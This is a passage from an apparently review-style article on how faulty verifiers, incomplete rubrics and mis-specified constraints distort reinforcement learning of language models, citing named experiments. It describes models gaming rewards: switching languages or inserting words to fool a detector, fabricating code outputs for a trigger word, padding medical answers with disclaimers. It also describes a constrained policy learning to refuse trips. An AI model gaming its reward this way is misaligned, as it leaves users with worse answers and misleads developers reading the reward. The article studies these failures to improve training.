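Random errors and systematic false negatives mostly delayed learning, although OLMo lost 13.5 points when the verifier rejected half of its right answers. When the verifier penalised the formatting mark, the models stopped using it and then improved as usual. Even a verifier that rejected right answers in English, which at first were almost all of them, caused only a longer delay. Qwen learned to answer in Chinese, and OLMo learned to insert repetitive English words that confused the language detector.

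Training plateaued because the verifier accepted near misses. By about step 50, it was accepting nearly every wrong answer along with the right ones. The answers within almost every group then received identical rewards, so training no longer pushed the models to become more precise.

The two trigger words show that the harm from a checking error depends heavily on the behaviour that comes with it. With either word, a model could earn full reward without doing the arithmetic. A model rewarded for "Certainly" put the word at the start of its answer and then mostly worked through the sum correctly, so it kept much of its skill but had little incentive to improve. A model rewarded for "python" wrote Python-like code, which it couldn't run, and then made up an output. Training strengthened this whole habit along with the word, and accuracy collapsed.

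Egashira and colleagues measure this with what they call conditional advantage. For a trigger $t$, they take the set $S_t$ of answers that contain it and average the advantages $A^*$ that a perfect verifier would have given them:

$$C(t) = \frac{1}{|S_t|}\sum_{y_i \in S_t} A^*(y_i)$$

A positive value means that answers with the trigger are better than average, and a negative value means that they are worse. The researchers then chose about 60 three-word phrases that OLMo already used in 5% to 15% of its answers, and trained a separate model with each phrase as the trigger. Four of them illustrate the pattern:

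| Trigger phrase | Share of answers at the start | Conditional advantage | Final share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| "to the result" | 12.1% | 0.27 | 68% |
| "add the first" | 5.1% | 0.21 | 72% |
| "reason step by" | 12.8% | −0.13 | 2% |
| "let me verify" | 5.9% | −0.14 | 89% |

The phrase "Reason step by" came from the prompt's instructions, and the model rewarded for using it ended up repeating the prompt instead of answering. Phrases with a positive conditional advantage spread along with correct reasoning, so they led to plateaus whether they were common or rare. The rarer phrases with a negative conditional advantage tended to disappear before they could do any harm.

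The verifier's error rate at the start of training would not have predicted these outcomes. The phrases "to the result" and "reason step by" were about equally common at first, but one model ended at 68% and the other at 2%. In another test, the researchers halved the range of near misses that the verifier accepted, so that it accepted only overestimates or only underestimates. This verifier made fewer errors at the start, yet the models trained with it did worse, apparently because it pushed them towards errors in one direction. The outcome also depends on the model. The "python" trigger did not harm Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, which never used the word during training.

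The harm also depends on how consistently the verifier makes the error. When the "python" trigger worked only half the time, the models did not exploit it and learned almost normally. This supports the earlier point that a stricter verifier can make a faulty rule more harmful, since a rule is harder to exploit when a careless verifier applies it only occasionally.

Using the perfect verifier at one step in ten meant that learning was only delayed in cases where it would otherwise have plateaued. Preventing the "python" collapse required using it at every second step, and even then the models usually kept the trigger and learned to combine it with correct reasoning. The main results held across three repetitions and in a model with 32 billion parameters, but the task is very simple and the researchers chose the errors themselves.

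### A rare bad answer that always passes

A verifier can have a high $J$ and still lead training astray. Suppose, as a made-up example, that 30% of a model's answers to a question are good, and the verifier accepts 90% of them. Another 69% are bad in ordinary ways, and it accepts 10% of those. The remaining 1% are bad in a way the rule overlooks, so the verifier always accepts them. The overall false positive rate is (0.69 × 0.1 + 0.01 × 1) / 0.70, or about 11%, so $J$ is about 0.79, which makes the verifier look good.

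To follow the three types through training, take the version of the update that Rad and colleagues derive for GRPO with a penalty on large changes to the policy. At each step, the share $p_i$ of type $i$ becomes

$$p_i' = \frac{p_i\,e^{\eta a_i}}{\sum_j p_j\,e^{\eta a_j}}$$

where $a_i$ is the verifier's acceptance rate for that type. (Leaving out the division by the standard deviation changes the speed but not the order of events.) With $\eta$ set to 1, the shares develop as follows:

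| Step | Good | Ordinary bad | Rare bad | Average reward | $J$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30.0% | 69.0% | 1.0% | 0.35 | 0.79 |
| 7 | 93.0% | 0.8% | 6.2% | 0.90 | 0.00 |
| 20 | 80.2% | 0.0% | 19.8% | 0.92 | −0.10 |
| 34 | 50.0% | 0.0% | 50.0% | 0.95 | −0.10 |
| 60 | 6.9% | 0.0% | 93.1% | 0.99 | −0.10 |

The ratio of the rare type to good answers grows by about 10.5% (a factor of $e^{0.1}$) at every step. This is hard to see at first because both are displacing the ordinary bad answers. By step 7 the ordinary bad answers are nearly gone, and almost all the remaining bad answers are the rare type, which the verifier always accepts. $J$ falls to zero and then turns negative, and good answers begin to decline. The average reward rises throughout, so an engineer watching it would think the run was succeeding.

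This is consistent with the theory, which gives the direction of learning at each moment and allows the error rates to change. A $J$ measured before training therefore describes only the answers the model was giving then.

The rare type takes over only because the verifier rejects 10% of good answers. If it accepted all of them, the two types would be rewarded equally and the rare one would settle at about 3%. The model must also produce the rare type during training, and a type that makes up 1% of answers appears in only about 8% of groups of eight. Under GRPO without the penalty, changes depend more heavily on how common a type already is, so good answers pull ahead of the rare type at first and the takeover comes much later. In a real model, the three types of answer are also not independent, so learning to avoid ordinary bad answers may make the rare kind less likely too.

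### Conflicting evidence on noise

Some experiments suggest that training can withstand a very unreliable verifier. In *The Climb Carves Wisdom Deeper Than the Summit*, Lv, Xie and colleagues (2025) reversed the rewards for a random share of mathematics questions. With 40% of questions reversed, Qwen2.5-7B's score on the standard MATH-500 test still rose from about 5% to 72%, compared with 76% when none were reversed. This is less surprising given that $J$ is still 0.2 when 40% of verdicts are wrong. At 50%, where $J$ is zero, the model learned nothing. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, which the theory does not predict. Gupta and Joshi also cite a coding experiment in which flipping 10% of individual verdicts lowered scores by 3.0 to 4.7 points.

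Some researchers had reported that a model trained entirely on wrong answers came within 5% of one trained on correct answers. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, found that many of the supposedly wrong answers were right. The answer key often listed only one of several valid solutions, or the checking program failed to recognise the same answer in another format. They used a stronger model, GPT-5 Pro, to list all valid answers to each problem, checked samples by hand, and removed 16.4% of the data. A model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored 8 to 10 points lower than one trained on correct answers, and no better than one rewarded only for putting its answer in a box.

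Unlike random flips, an incorrect answer key rewards the same mistake every time. In this case the mistakes had come from the model that the researchers were training, so it was already inclined to make them. Algorithms designed to cope with noise did not solve the problem. Bridgewater AIA Labs' *Noisy Data Breaks RLVR* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that with half the answers wrong, each of five improved algorithms lost more than 5% on at least one test. One of the five was the forward correction, which Gupta and Joshi say failed even when it had the true error rates.

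Zhu and Kang also studied mistakes made by human annotators. These are closer to errors in safety rules because the annotators were trying to get the answers right, as the author of a rule would be. Zhu and Kang found and corrected errors in 372 of 600 examples from a widely used dataset for translating questions into database queries. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5% to 12% lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

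Researchers also dispute whether a developer can make up for a poor verifier with more computing power, as the theory suggests for random errors. Mitsuhashi, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Empirical Compute-Supervision Tradeoffs in RLVR*, tested this on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. They trained two small Qwen models with false positive and false negative rates from 0 to 50%, and with 8, 16 or 32 answers per question. More answers helped at every noise level but didn't fully make up for the errors. According to the curve they fitted for the larger model, going from 8 to 32 answers raises accuracy by about 7 points, while error rates of 40% for both kinds lower it by about 18.

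They ran each setting only once, for a single pass through the data, and used a penalty for moving away from the original model. Rad and colleagues' own theory predicts that training with such a penalty settles at a point that depends on $J$, so the persistent gap doesn't refute it. Extra computing power also compensated for the errors in some of their additional runs. The larger model did better with 30% errors and 64 answers per question than with a perfect verifier and 4 answers.

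In Rad and colleagues' coding runs, false positives did more damage than false negatives. Mitsuhashi and colleagues conclude the opposite, but their evidence is weak. Their fitted curve shows almost identical effects for the two kinds of error, and it implies that a moderate amount of either one alone is better than none.

The most carefully controlled study of real verifier errors, *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026), found that they did almost no harm. It compared two sets of tests for the same 250 programming tasks. The original set has about three tests per task and lets some wrong programs through. A later project added a separate set of about 105 tests per task. Zhang trained the same 1.5-billion-parameter model on each set, with five repetitions of 400 steps, and fixed the main analyses in advance so that the results couldn't influence the choice.

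The leaky tests inflated the training reward by 8.37 points, but the model trained on them was only 0.20 points worse on new tasks, and the data ruled out a gap of more than about 0.75 points. Zhang audited all 2,821 wrongly rewarded programs and found real errors in nearly half, so the small gap can't be explained by the leaks being harmless technicalities. The other programs had failed the added tests for reasons that didn't make them clearly wrong.

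The model did not exploit these errors, even though they were systematic in that the same wrong program passed the same weak tests every time. Zhang found that the untrained model already wrote the same kinds of faulty program and that their share did not grow during training. In the largest category, all 55 wrong programs were different. There was apparently no equivalent of "Certainly", a single feature that would earn undeserved reward across many tasks. Most wrong programs failed, so the average signal still favoured correct code. Larger models or longer training might give a different result.

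Gupta and Joshi reconcile most of these findings in a similar way. Random errors mainly slow training, errors that the model can learn to trigger can ruin training, and errors that it can't trigger have limited or gradual effects. They also point out that the evidence is narrow, since 44 of the 46 studies in their review that trained a model used one from the Qwen family. One of these models, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from random rewards, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. Given the first 60% of the text, it could also complete more than half of the test's problems word for word, so they were probably in its training data and its apparent tolerance of noise may partly be memorization.

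### Carrying the results over to safety rules

All of these experiments used tasks whose answers a program or an expert could check. The algebra of $J$ doesn't depend on the subject, and there is some evidence that its sign matters for written criteria too. Gupta and Joshi cite an experiment in which training on rubrics with reversed criteria cut a model's score from 23.4 to 2.9. But few expert-written rules are that wrong. A more typical faulty rule is right in most cases and consistently wrong in a few, so the experiments with planted triggers are a better guide to its effects than those with random flips.

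Those experiments suggest that the effect of a faulty rule may depend on how often the model already does what the rule wrongly rewards, and on what else tends to come with that behaviour. A stock referral to a doctor is common and easy to add to a good answer, much like "Certainly". A model would probably learn to include it everywhere, and the criterion would then no longer distinguish between answers. A rule that wrongly rewards refusing to discuss medication could act more like "python", because a refusal replaces the useful answer. These are predictions by analogy, and nobody has tested them with conditional advantage on safety rules.

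False negatives may be more harmful for safety rules than for arithmetic. In arithmetic, a model that avoids a formatting mark or switches to Chinese can still give the right number. But if a rule meant to prevent overdoses rejects every answer that mentions a dose, the model could earn its reward by leaving doses out, including the maximum safe dose that a parent is asking about. On a graph of the reward, this failure would look like the harmless delays in the arithmetic experiments.

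The arithmetic researchers could also see a plateau or collapse as it happened, because they had a perfect verifier for comparison. A safety rule can be compared only with its author's intention. Measuring conditional advantage would require experts to grade a sample of answers without the rule, and they would often disagree, as the physicians in HealthBench did.

Most safety rules are one criterion among many, but a faulty criterion can do a lot of damage under GRPO even if its weight is small. GRPO divides each reward's difference from the group mean by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If eight answers differ only on the faulty criterion, this division cancels its weight, so a criterion worth 2 points out of 12 produces the same advantages as one worth all 12. This is most likely late in training, when the model meets the other criteria nearly every time.

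## What training does with the things a rule leaves out

The arithmetic experiments used verifiers that gave wrong verdicts, but an incomplete rule can cause trouble even when every verdict is right. Suppose a rubric checks whether an answer lists the symptoms of a disease but has no item about length. Training on this rubric can make the answer's length worse, because the model can get a higher score by sacrificing qualities the rubric omits.

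### Why omitted qualities decline

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model a person who values several attributes of the world but can describe only some of them to a machine. The attributes draw on shared resources, so beyond some point the machine can raise one only by lowering another. As long as any resources still support an omitted attribute, the machine can raise a rewarded one slightly by moving them, so it continues until the omitted attributes reach their lowest possible level.

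A two-attribute example shows how this unfolds. Suppose an answer's value is its completeness $x$ plus its clarity $y$, and a reader's limited attention imposes the constraint $x^2 + y^2 \le 100$. (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell use a constraint of this form for a content recommendation system with four attributes.) The model starts at $x = 6$ and $y = 8$, and training rewards only completeness:

| Completeness (rewarded) | Clarity (omitted) | Total value |
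|---|---|---|
| 6.00 | 8.00 | 14.00 |
| 7.07 | 7.07 | 14.14 |
| 8.00 | 6.00 | 14.00 |
| 9.50 | 3.12 | 12.62 |
| 10.00 | 0.00 | 10.00 |

The reward rises at every step, but the total value rises slightly and then falls. The first steps help because completeness is scarcer at the start, and each extra point of an attribute takes more to achieve than the last. A developer who tested the model early would therefore see a real improvement.

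The loss stops at 4 points here because completeness peaks at 10 when clarity reaches zero, and lowering clarity further would not raise it. The main theorem gives conditions under which the loss has no limit. Changing the world far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either impossible or undesirable, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. For example, if the constraint is instead $e^x + e^y \le 2$ and the starting point is $x = y = 0$, completeness can never exceed $\ln 2$, or about 0.693. By the time it reaches 0.69, clarity has fallen to about −5.1, and it continues to fall without limit.

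The theorem assumes that the attributes compete and that the machine fully optimises its score. Neither is certain in practice. Some omitted qualities improve along with the rewarded ones, and developers stop training after a fixed number of steps and often penalise the model for moving far from its original version. The theorem therefore gives a reason to expect a decline but can't predict its size in a particular training run.

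Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also examine two remedies. In the first, the machine keeps every omitted attribute at its starting level, so any gain in the score is a real gain. However, someone would have to make the machine protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the second, the person regularly revises the score to cover whatever they currently care about most. This guarantees improvement only if the machine wastes no resources and changes the world slowly relative to how often the person revises the score.

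### Mistakes by the verifier

To test whether real rubrics cause such a decline, researchers must first separate the rubric's effect from that of a weak verifier. Mahmoud and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions and, separately, on about 19,800 science questions. For each subject, they did one run with GPT-4o-mini, a weak verifier, and one with the stronger GPT-OSS-120B. The reward was the usual weighted share of criteria met. All the weights in the training rubrics were positive, so a rubric could penalise a fault only through a positively worded item such as "The answer contains no medically incorrect statements".

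Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the criteria that the verifier had newly credited since the previous check. They asked what share of this credit all three models on their stronger panel would reject, and called the result the exploitation rate:

$$E(t) = \frac{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}\, J_{i,k}}{\sum_{i,k} w_{i,k}\, N_{i,k}}$$

For question $i$ and criterion $k$, $w$ is the criterion's weight, $N$ is 1 if the credit is new, and $J$ is 1 if the panel unanimously rejects it. Under the weak verifier, the rate rose from 39% to 65% in medicine and from 63% to 75% in science. Under the strong verifier, it stayed between 15% and 21% in medicine and between 19% and 28% in science, with no upward trend. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters showed about the same rise under the weak verifier.

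The answers also got worse under the weak verifier. The medical model's score on HealthBench, which was not used in training, rose from 0.214 to 0.293 by step 200, then fell to 0.277 by step 450. Under the strong verifier, it reached 0.319 and stayed close to that. The exploitation rate alone would not show this decline, since it could rise simply because real improvements had run out, leaving a larger share of mistaken credit.

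The four runs produced 53,447 cases of mistaken credit, which the researchers had language models describe and sort into three kinds. The following examples, for a question about a medicine, are invented:

- In 36.0% of cases, the verifier accepted part of a requirement as the whole. For example, it might accept one side effect when the criterion requires two.
- In 34.6%, it treated something unstated as if the answer had stated it. It might credit a warning against driving because the answer mentions drowsiness.
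- In 29.4%, it matched too loosely. It might accept a general remark about side effects in place of a specific warning about liver damage.

The weak verifier made about seven times as many of these mistakes as the strong one, but the proportion of each kind was nearly the same. Developers can therefore expect a better verifier to make fewer mistakes of the same kinds.

Fan and Yoon (2026), in *MetaRubric*, tested the second kind more directly. They took 1,000 answers that had earned credit for a criterion and had a model delete everything the criterion required. Of the two verifiers, GPT-4o-mini still gave the credit in 82.0% of cases, and the newer GPT-5.4-mini in 69.8%. When the deletions removed only generic statements, they kept the credit in 93.1% and 95.0% of cases, respectively. The verifiers' verdicts therefore depended only weakly on whether the answer contained the required content.

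### Higher scores for worse answers

A strong verifier removes most of this mistaken credit, which makes the rubric's own gaps easier to see. Mahmoud and colleagues had their panel of three models compare answers from the medical model trained with the strong verifier against those from the original model. The panel preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when it used the rubric, but preferred the original model on 78.4% when it judged without the rubric.

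The judges without the rubric also rated each answer from 1 to 7 on several dimensions. The last column gives the corresponding changes on HealthBench questions:

| Dimension | Original model | Trained model | Change | Change on HealthBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 | +1.07 | +0.84 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 | −0.85 | −0.42 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 | −2.91 | −1.38 |
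| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 | −1.10 | −0.27 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 | −0.15 | +0.03 |
| Overall quality | 4.91 | 3.89 | −1.02 | −0.24 |

Completeness improved, and conciseness suffered most. The average answer grew from 2,086 to 5,778 characters.

The researchers attribute this to an imbalance in the rubrics. They had a language model sort 12,956 rubric items into presence criteria, which reward an answer for containing something such as a fact, a disclaimer or a formatting feature, and absence criteria, which penalise errors or unwanted content. Presence criteria carried 90.2% of the weight and absence criteria 8.6%, with the rest unclassified. During training, the share of presence criteria that the model met rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of absence criteria it met fell from 51.6% to 49.6%.

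The largest rise was in safety disclaimers, such as "consult a healthcare provider before taking any action". The model met 25.6% of these items at the start of training and 60.4% at the end, much as the arithmetic models learned to add "Certainly". The share it met of items that rule something out, such as "The response does not fabricate any eligibility criteria", fell from 59.4% to 53.0%.

This imbalance is understandable, because a physician can list five facts that a good answer should contain but can't list every false or irrelevant thing it might contain. The physician may also assume that a colleague wouldn't pad an answer with doubtful claims, but training doesn't discourage the model from doing so.

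The two-attribute example suggests one explanation for the result. Each added claim takes some of the reader's attention and might be wrong. When the model met more presence criteria on a given question, its answers tended to contain more claims (a correlation of 0.44) and more incorrect claims (0.20), but the proportion of claims that were incorrect barely changed (−0.01). The model may therefore have made more errors mainly because it said more, and a rubric that gives credit for each correct statement doesn't discourage that.

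HealthBench's physician-written rubrics are less lopsided, with 76.1% of the weight on presence and 22.5% on absence. When the researchers repeated the comparison on HealthBench, the split was smaller. Excluding ties, the panel preferred the trained model on 68% of questions with the rubric, and the original model on 57% without it. This fits the researchers' explanation. But the trained model had still learned from the machine-written rubrics, so the comparison doesn't show what training on physicians' rubrics would do.

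The evidence has other limits. Language models drafted the training rubrics, judged the answers and counted the incorrect claims. The panel's verdicts on individual criteria matched those of medical experts about as well as experts match one another, but physicians often disagree on HealthBench, so this is a modest standard. The researchers don't report a similar check for the overall comparisons. The judges who worked without the rubric also had a scoring guide that penalised padding and emphasised factual errors. A reader who wants a thorough answer might rate the trained model higher than these judges did.

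Each configuration also had only one training run. The researchers did not vary the balance of presence and absence criteria to see whether quality recovered, so the case against presence criteria rests on correlations. The evidence is clearer that a better verifier helps but does not solve the problem. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, overall quality in medicine fell by 2.26 points under the weak verifier and 0.95 under the strong one. In science, it fell by 1.65 and 0.31 points, respectively.

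### Stopping before quality falls

If quality rises before it falls, a developer could stop training at the peak. The developer can't find the peak from the training reward, which keeps rising, and regular grading by a panel of strong models is expensive. Mahmoud and colleagues propose a cheaper signal, the self-internalization gap, which requires no outside judge.

At each check, the model writes ten answers to each of 300 questions with the rubric in its prompt. The researchers then calculate how probable those answers are for the same model with and without the rubric:

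$$\Delta = \text{average of}\ \big[\,\ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question}) - \ell(\text{answer} \mid \text{question, rubric})\,\big]$$

Here $\ell$ is the average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word). The gap is normally negative because the model wrote the answers while it could see the rubric. It moves towards zero as the model learns to write such answers without the rubric.

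The gap correlated strongly with the panel's scores within each run (0.91 to 0.97). Under the weak verifier, it peaked mid-run and then levelled off or reversed. In the medical runs, the gap peaked at the same check as the panel's scores for the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models, and 75 steps before them for the 32-billion-parameter model.

But the gap measures how far the model has learned to write as if it had the rubric, so it can't detect what the rubric omits. In the strong-verifier runs, the judges without the rubric preferred the original model's medical answers, but the gap kept closing until the end of training, so a developer relying on it would have continued training.

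### Dropping criteria at random

In *Rubric Dropout*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026) try to make the rubric harder to exploit by ignoring a random fraction of its criteria at each training step, always keeping at least three. They score all 16 answers to a question with the same reduced rubric, so comparisons within the group remain fair.

Let $f$ be the fraction dropped, and let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's verdict on criterion $k$ and the group's average. Before GRPO divides by the standard deviation, dropout shrinks every answer's expected advantage by the same factor, $1 - f$, so on average it favours no answer over another. It also adds variance of

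$$f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\,\delta_k^2$$

When criteria are dropped at random, an answer's lead varies most if it comes from one heavily weighted criterion. For example, if half the criteria are dropped, an answer that leads by 4 points on a single criterion has an expected lead of 2, as does an answer that leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. But the variance is 4 for the first and 1 for the second. A trick that satisfies one criterion therefore earns a less steady reward than a broadly better answer. The researchers offer this as an intuition, not as an established explanation of their results.

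They trained models with 1.7 to 8 billion parameters, using GPT-4o-mini as the verifier, and had a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, grade them on separate benchmarks. For the largest model, the scores were as follows:

| Criteria dropped | Medicine, best | Medicine, steps 400–600 | Science, best | Science, steps 400–600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 28.2 | 67.5 | 50.4 |
| About 30% | 30.9 | 29.2 | 69.4 | 56.8 |
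| About 50% | 31.5 | 30.1 | 69.8 | 57.4 |

Dropout barely changed the best score in medicine and raised it by about 2 points in science. Its main benefit was that scores fell less after their peak. Late in the science run without dropout, every answer hit the length limit. Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to 27.7, probably because the remaining criteria no longer covered enough of what makes an answer good.

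Rubrics often state the same requirement twice. Ordinary dropout removes each criterion independently about half the time, so it removes both copies only about a quarter of the time. A variant called Block Dropout groups similar criteria and drops them together, which removes the requirement about half the time. Models trained with Block Dropout scored 0.8 to 2.8 points higher than those trained with ordinary dropout across both subjects and all three model sizes. Nearly all of these results come from single training runs.

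Dropout can't add a criterion that nobody wrote. It could also be risky when safety depends mostly on one criterion. If only one criterion checks for overdoses, dropping half the criteria would leave it out of the reward about half the time. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest exempting criteria that must always count, but they haven't tested this.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Someone has to notice that a criterion is missing before it can be added. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Armor*, use language models to look for such gaps before training begins. One model writes an answer that should earn full marks while doing the task badly. If the verifier gives it full marks and a separate judge confirms a serious fault, another model revises the rubric. The revision is kept only if the bad answer now loses marks and a reviewer agrees that the other valid criteria have survived.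 The cycle repeats up to seven times. In one example, the rubric checks only that an answer names Paris as the capital of France. An answer that also places Paris in Asia earns full marks until the revision adds a check.

The researchers measured a rubric's quality by counting how often it gave the higher score to the answer known to be better in a pair. Rubrics that a model wrote in a single attempt were right 70.1% of the time on average, compared with 74.0% for those from the best competing method and 77.1% for repaired ones. The repaired rubrics were hardly longer, with the average number of criteria on one group of tests rising from 4.36 to 4.66.

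When the attacking model only described possible faults instead of writing actual bad answers, accuracy reached just 71.7%, and the revised rubrics did worse than the originals on two of the nine tests. The researchers suggest that repairs for unconfirmed faults can penalise good answers.

The researchers then trained three small models with each set of rubrics, and the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures. The benefit varied widely. On a test of general helpfulness that adjusts for length, the repaired rubrics raised the weakest model's win rate from 18.2% to 24.3%, and the strongest model's from 41.7% to 42.4%.

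Language models wrote these rubrics, so the experiments don't show how much the method would improve a rubric written by an expert. An expert's rubric may have fewer obvious gaps and more that require specialist knowledge. The method can find a gap only if one model exploits it and another identifies the harm. If neither model can identify a dangerous drug interaction, the rubric will still lack it after seven rounds. The judge can also be wrong, and the repair then adds the judge's mistake to the rubric.

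### Revising a rubric during training

A model under training may find gaps in a rubric that nobody anticipated, which is a reason to revise the rubric as the model learns. Fan and Yoon's system does this in stages, keeping the rubric fixed within each one. The verifier scores each criterion separately on whether the answer satisfies it, whether the required content is present, and whether evidence supports it, and only the lowest score counts. Between stages, the system gives more weight to the types of criteria that the model often fails, and a language model rewrites unclear items. The system accepts a rewrite only if it preserves the original requirement and brings verdicts closer to those of a reference panel.

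With Qwen3-4B, the system scored 78.4% on PubMedQA, a set of questions about medical research abstracts, compared with 72.4% for ordinary GRPO. On the accuracy criteria of HealthBench's hardest questions, it scored 13.0, compared with 10.6 for GRPO. But the advantage nearly disappears against better training algorithms such as Dr. GRPO, which scored 76.6% on PubMedQA and 13.3 on HealthBench. Each result comes from one training run.

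During training on HealthBench, the system revised 45.2% of the 10,448 physician-written criteria at least once. When Fan and Yoon retrained the original model on the final rubric alone, its HealthBench score rose only from 8.8 to 9.0, about 5% of the full system's gain. They suggest that the benefit came largely from adjusting the rubric as the model's errors changed.

Revisions must preserve the rubric's original meaning, which keeps the rubric from drifting towards whatever the model already does but also prevents revisions from adding a missing requirement or removing a wrong one. Two other parts of the reward cover some omissions by acting as general absence criteria, whatever the rubric contains. One caps the score of an answer whose claims lack support, and the other lowers the score of an answer that is irrelevant, incoherent or padded. Removing the three-part scoring and the cap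 together lowered the HealthBench score by 1.2 points, but the researchers didn't test the system without the penalty for padding.

### Treating a written reward as evidence

All of these remedies still have the model pursue some version of the written reward. Inverse reward design instead treats the written reward as evidence of what the designer wanted. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with a robot that must cross a map to reach a target. Its designer expects only dirt and grass, so the reward favours short routes and dirt paths. The real map also contains lava, which the designer never considered, and a robot that takes the reward literally may drive straight through it.

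The method assumes that designers tend to write rewards that produce good behaviour in the setting they have in mind. Let $w^*$ be the weights that the designer really wants for each type of terrain, $\tilde w$ the weights they wrote, and $\tilde M$ the setting they had in mind. Then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\!\big(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\big)$$

where $\tilde\phi$ is the average amount of each terrain that a robot would cross in $\tilde M$ if it followed $\tilde w$, and $\beta$ reflects how good the designer is at writing rewards. Bayes' rule turns this into a probability for each possible $w^*$. Since $\tilde M$ contains no lava, the lava entry in $\tilde\phi$ is zero whatever the designer writes. The written reward therefore carries no information about lava, and the robot remains as uncertain about it as before.

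Uncertainty alone doesn't make the robot careful. Suppose the direct route takes four steps and crosses one lava cell, the detour takes six, and each step costs 1 point. If the lava is equally likely to be worth −10, 0 or +10, the direct route scores −4 on average and beats the detour's −6. The researchers therefore have the robot choose the route with the best worst case. The direct route could score −14, so the robot takes the detour.

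In simulations, robots using this method reliably avoided lava when they could identify each terrain. They also avoided it when they had only raw sensor readings and the designer had provided no way to detect lava. They did worse when the reward depended on a classifier that recognised only the expected terrains, because the classifier could mistake lava for the target.

The same reasoning could apply to the rubric item about consulting a healthcare provider. If its author had only routine questions in mind, the item is good evidence about routine questions but almost none about cardiac arrest. But using the method requires knowing which cases the author considered. If the item appears in a rubric for a question about cardiac arrest, the method would treat it as meant for that emergency and therefore as reliable.

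A robot that plans for the worst case also avoids anything unfamiliar, including good things. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a giant pot of gold, and expect that robots will need to ask the designer about such cases. A medical model would make the equivalent mistake if it withheld useful advice whenever a question was unusual. The method also can't recover an intention outside the possibilities it considers. For instance, if the robot described terrain only by colour values, there might be no set of weights that amounted to "avoid lava".

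The method also requires developers to know more about the designer than they usually do. According to *Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018), it assumes that the alternatives the designer could have written are known, along with the behaviour each would produce. For a medical rubric, the alternatives would be all the other rubrics the physician might have written, and working out their effects could mean training a model on each.

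Finally, the method assumes that designers don't make systematic errors. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) describes a related approach that infers the designer's intention by combining rewards written separately for several settings. This resembles writing a separate rubric for each question, and comparing the rubrics could reveal an omission in one of them. But the approach treats the rewards as independent given the true intention. If a physician leaves the same thing out of every rubric, combining them will only strengthen the inference that the physician doesn't care about it.

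## Faulty rules that limit or block actions

The rules discussed so far act as scores, so a model can make up for breaking one by doing well on others. An expert can also write a rule as a constraint that limits average harm or a shield that blocks actions outright. Most experiments with such rules use games and simulated robots or vehicles, not language models.

### Constraints with the wrong cost or limit

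The expert behind a constraint supplies a cost, which measures the harm, and a limit $d$. Training then looks for the policy $\pi$ that solves

$$\max_\pi\; J_R(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_C(\pi)\le d$$

where $J_R$ is the expected total reward and $J_C$ the expected total cost. The usual method combines the two in a single formula, the Lagrangian:

$$\mathcal{L}(\pi,\lambda)=J_R(\pi)-\lambda\,\big(J_C(\pi)-d\big)$$

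The multiplier $\lambda$ is the penalty on the policy for each unit of cost. Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues explain in *Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) that the penalty rises while the measured cost exceeds the limit and falls, but never below zero, while the cost is under it.

Suppose a driverless car can take a fast route past a school, for a reward of 10 and a cost of 1, or a slow route, for a reward of 6 and no cost. If the average cost per trip is limited to 0.1, the best policy takes the fast route on one trip in ten and earns an average reward of 6.4. The Lagrange multiplier $\lambda$ is then 4, which makes the two routes equally attractive, since 10 − 4 = 6. $\lambda$ is also the rate at which tightening the limit reduces the average reward, so tightening it by 0.01 lowers the average reward by 0.04.

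If the fast route passes a care home instead, and the expert's cost covers only schools, the measured cost is zero, so $\lambda$ falls to zero and the car takes the fast route every time. The expert can also make the opposite mistake and assign a cost to something harmless. If the school is closed for the summer, the car still takes the slow route nine times out of ten and gives up 3.6 points of reward with no safety benefit. If the expert sets the limit at 0.1 when it should have been 0.05, the car passes the school twice as often as it should, but the training figures still show full compliance.

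Sometimes no policy can satisfy the rule. Suppose the slow route also passes a school on some days, which gives it an average cost of 0.15. Once $\lambda$ exceeds about 4.7, the car always takes the slow route, but the cost stays above the limit and $\lambda$ keeps rising. A multiplier that climbs without end is therefore a sign that the rule may be faulty. An overly strict limit can also teach a system to refuse. If the car can refuse trips, for no reward and no cost, the rule becomes satisfiable again, and the best policy is to refuse one trip in three and take the slow route on the rest.

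Girgis and colleagues stop multipliers from growing forever by making them and the weight on the reward add up to 1. An impossible constraint would then gradually take nearly all the weight, leaving almost none for the reward or for other constraints, even sound ones. They also standardise the reward and each cost separately before combining them, because otherwise a change in one multiplier can shift the balance among all the others. This makes constraints more dependable, including mistaken ones.

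A policy can also break a well-written constraint because training underestimates the policy's future costs. *Controlling Underestimation Bias in Constrained Reinforcement Learning for Safe Exploration* (2026) describes a remedy that adds a cost based on the agent's memory, which improved compliance in simulated navigation among several hazards. This remedy would presumably not help with the care home, because the agent's memory can't contain a cost that nobody recorded.

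### One decision under a shield

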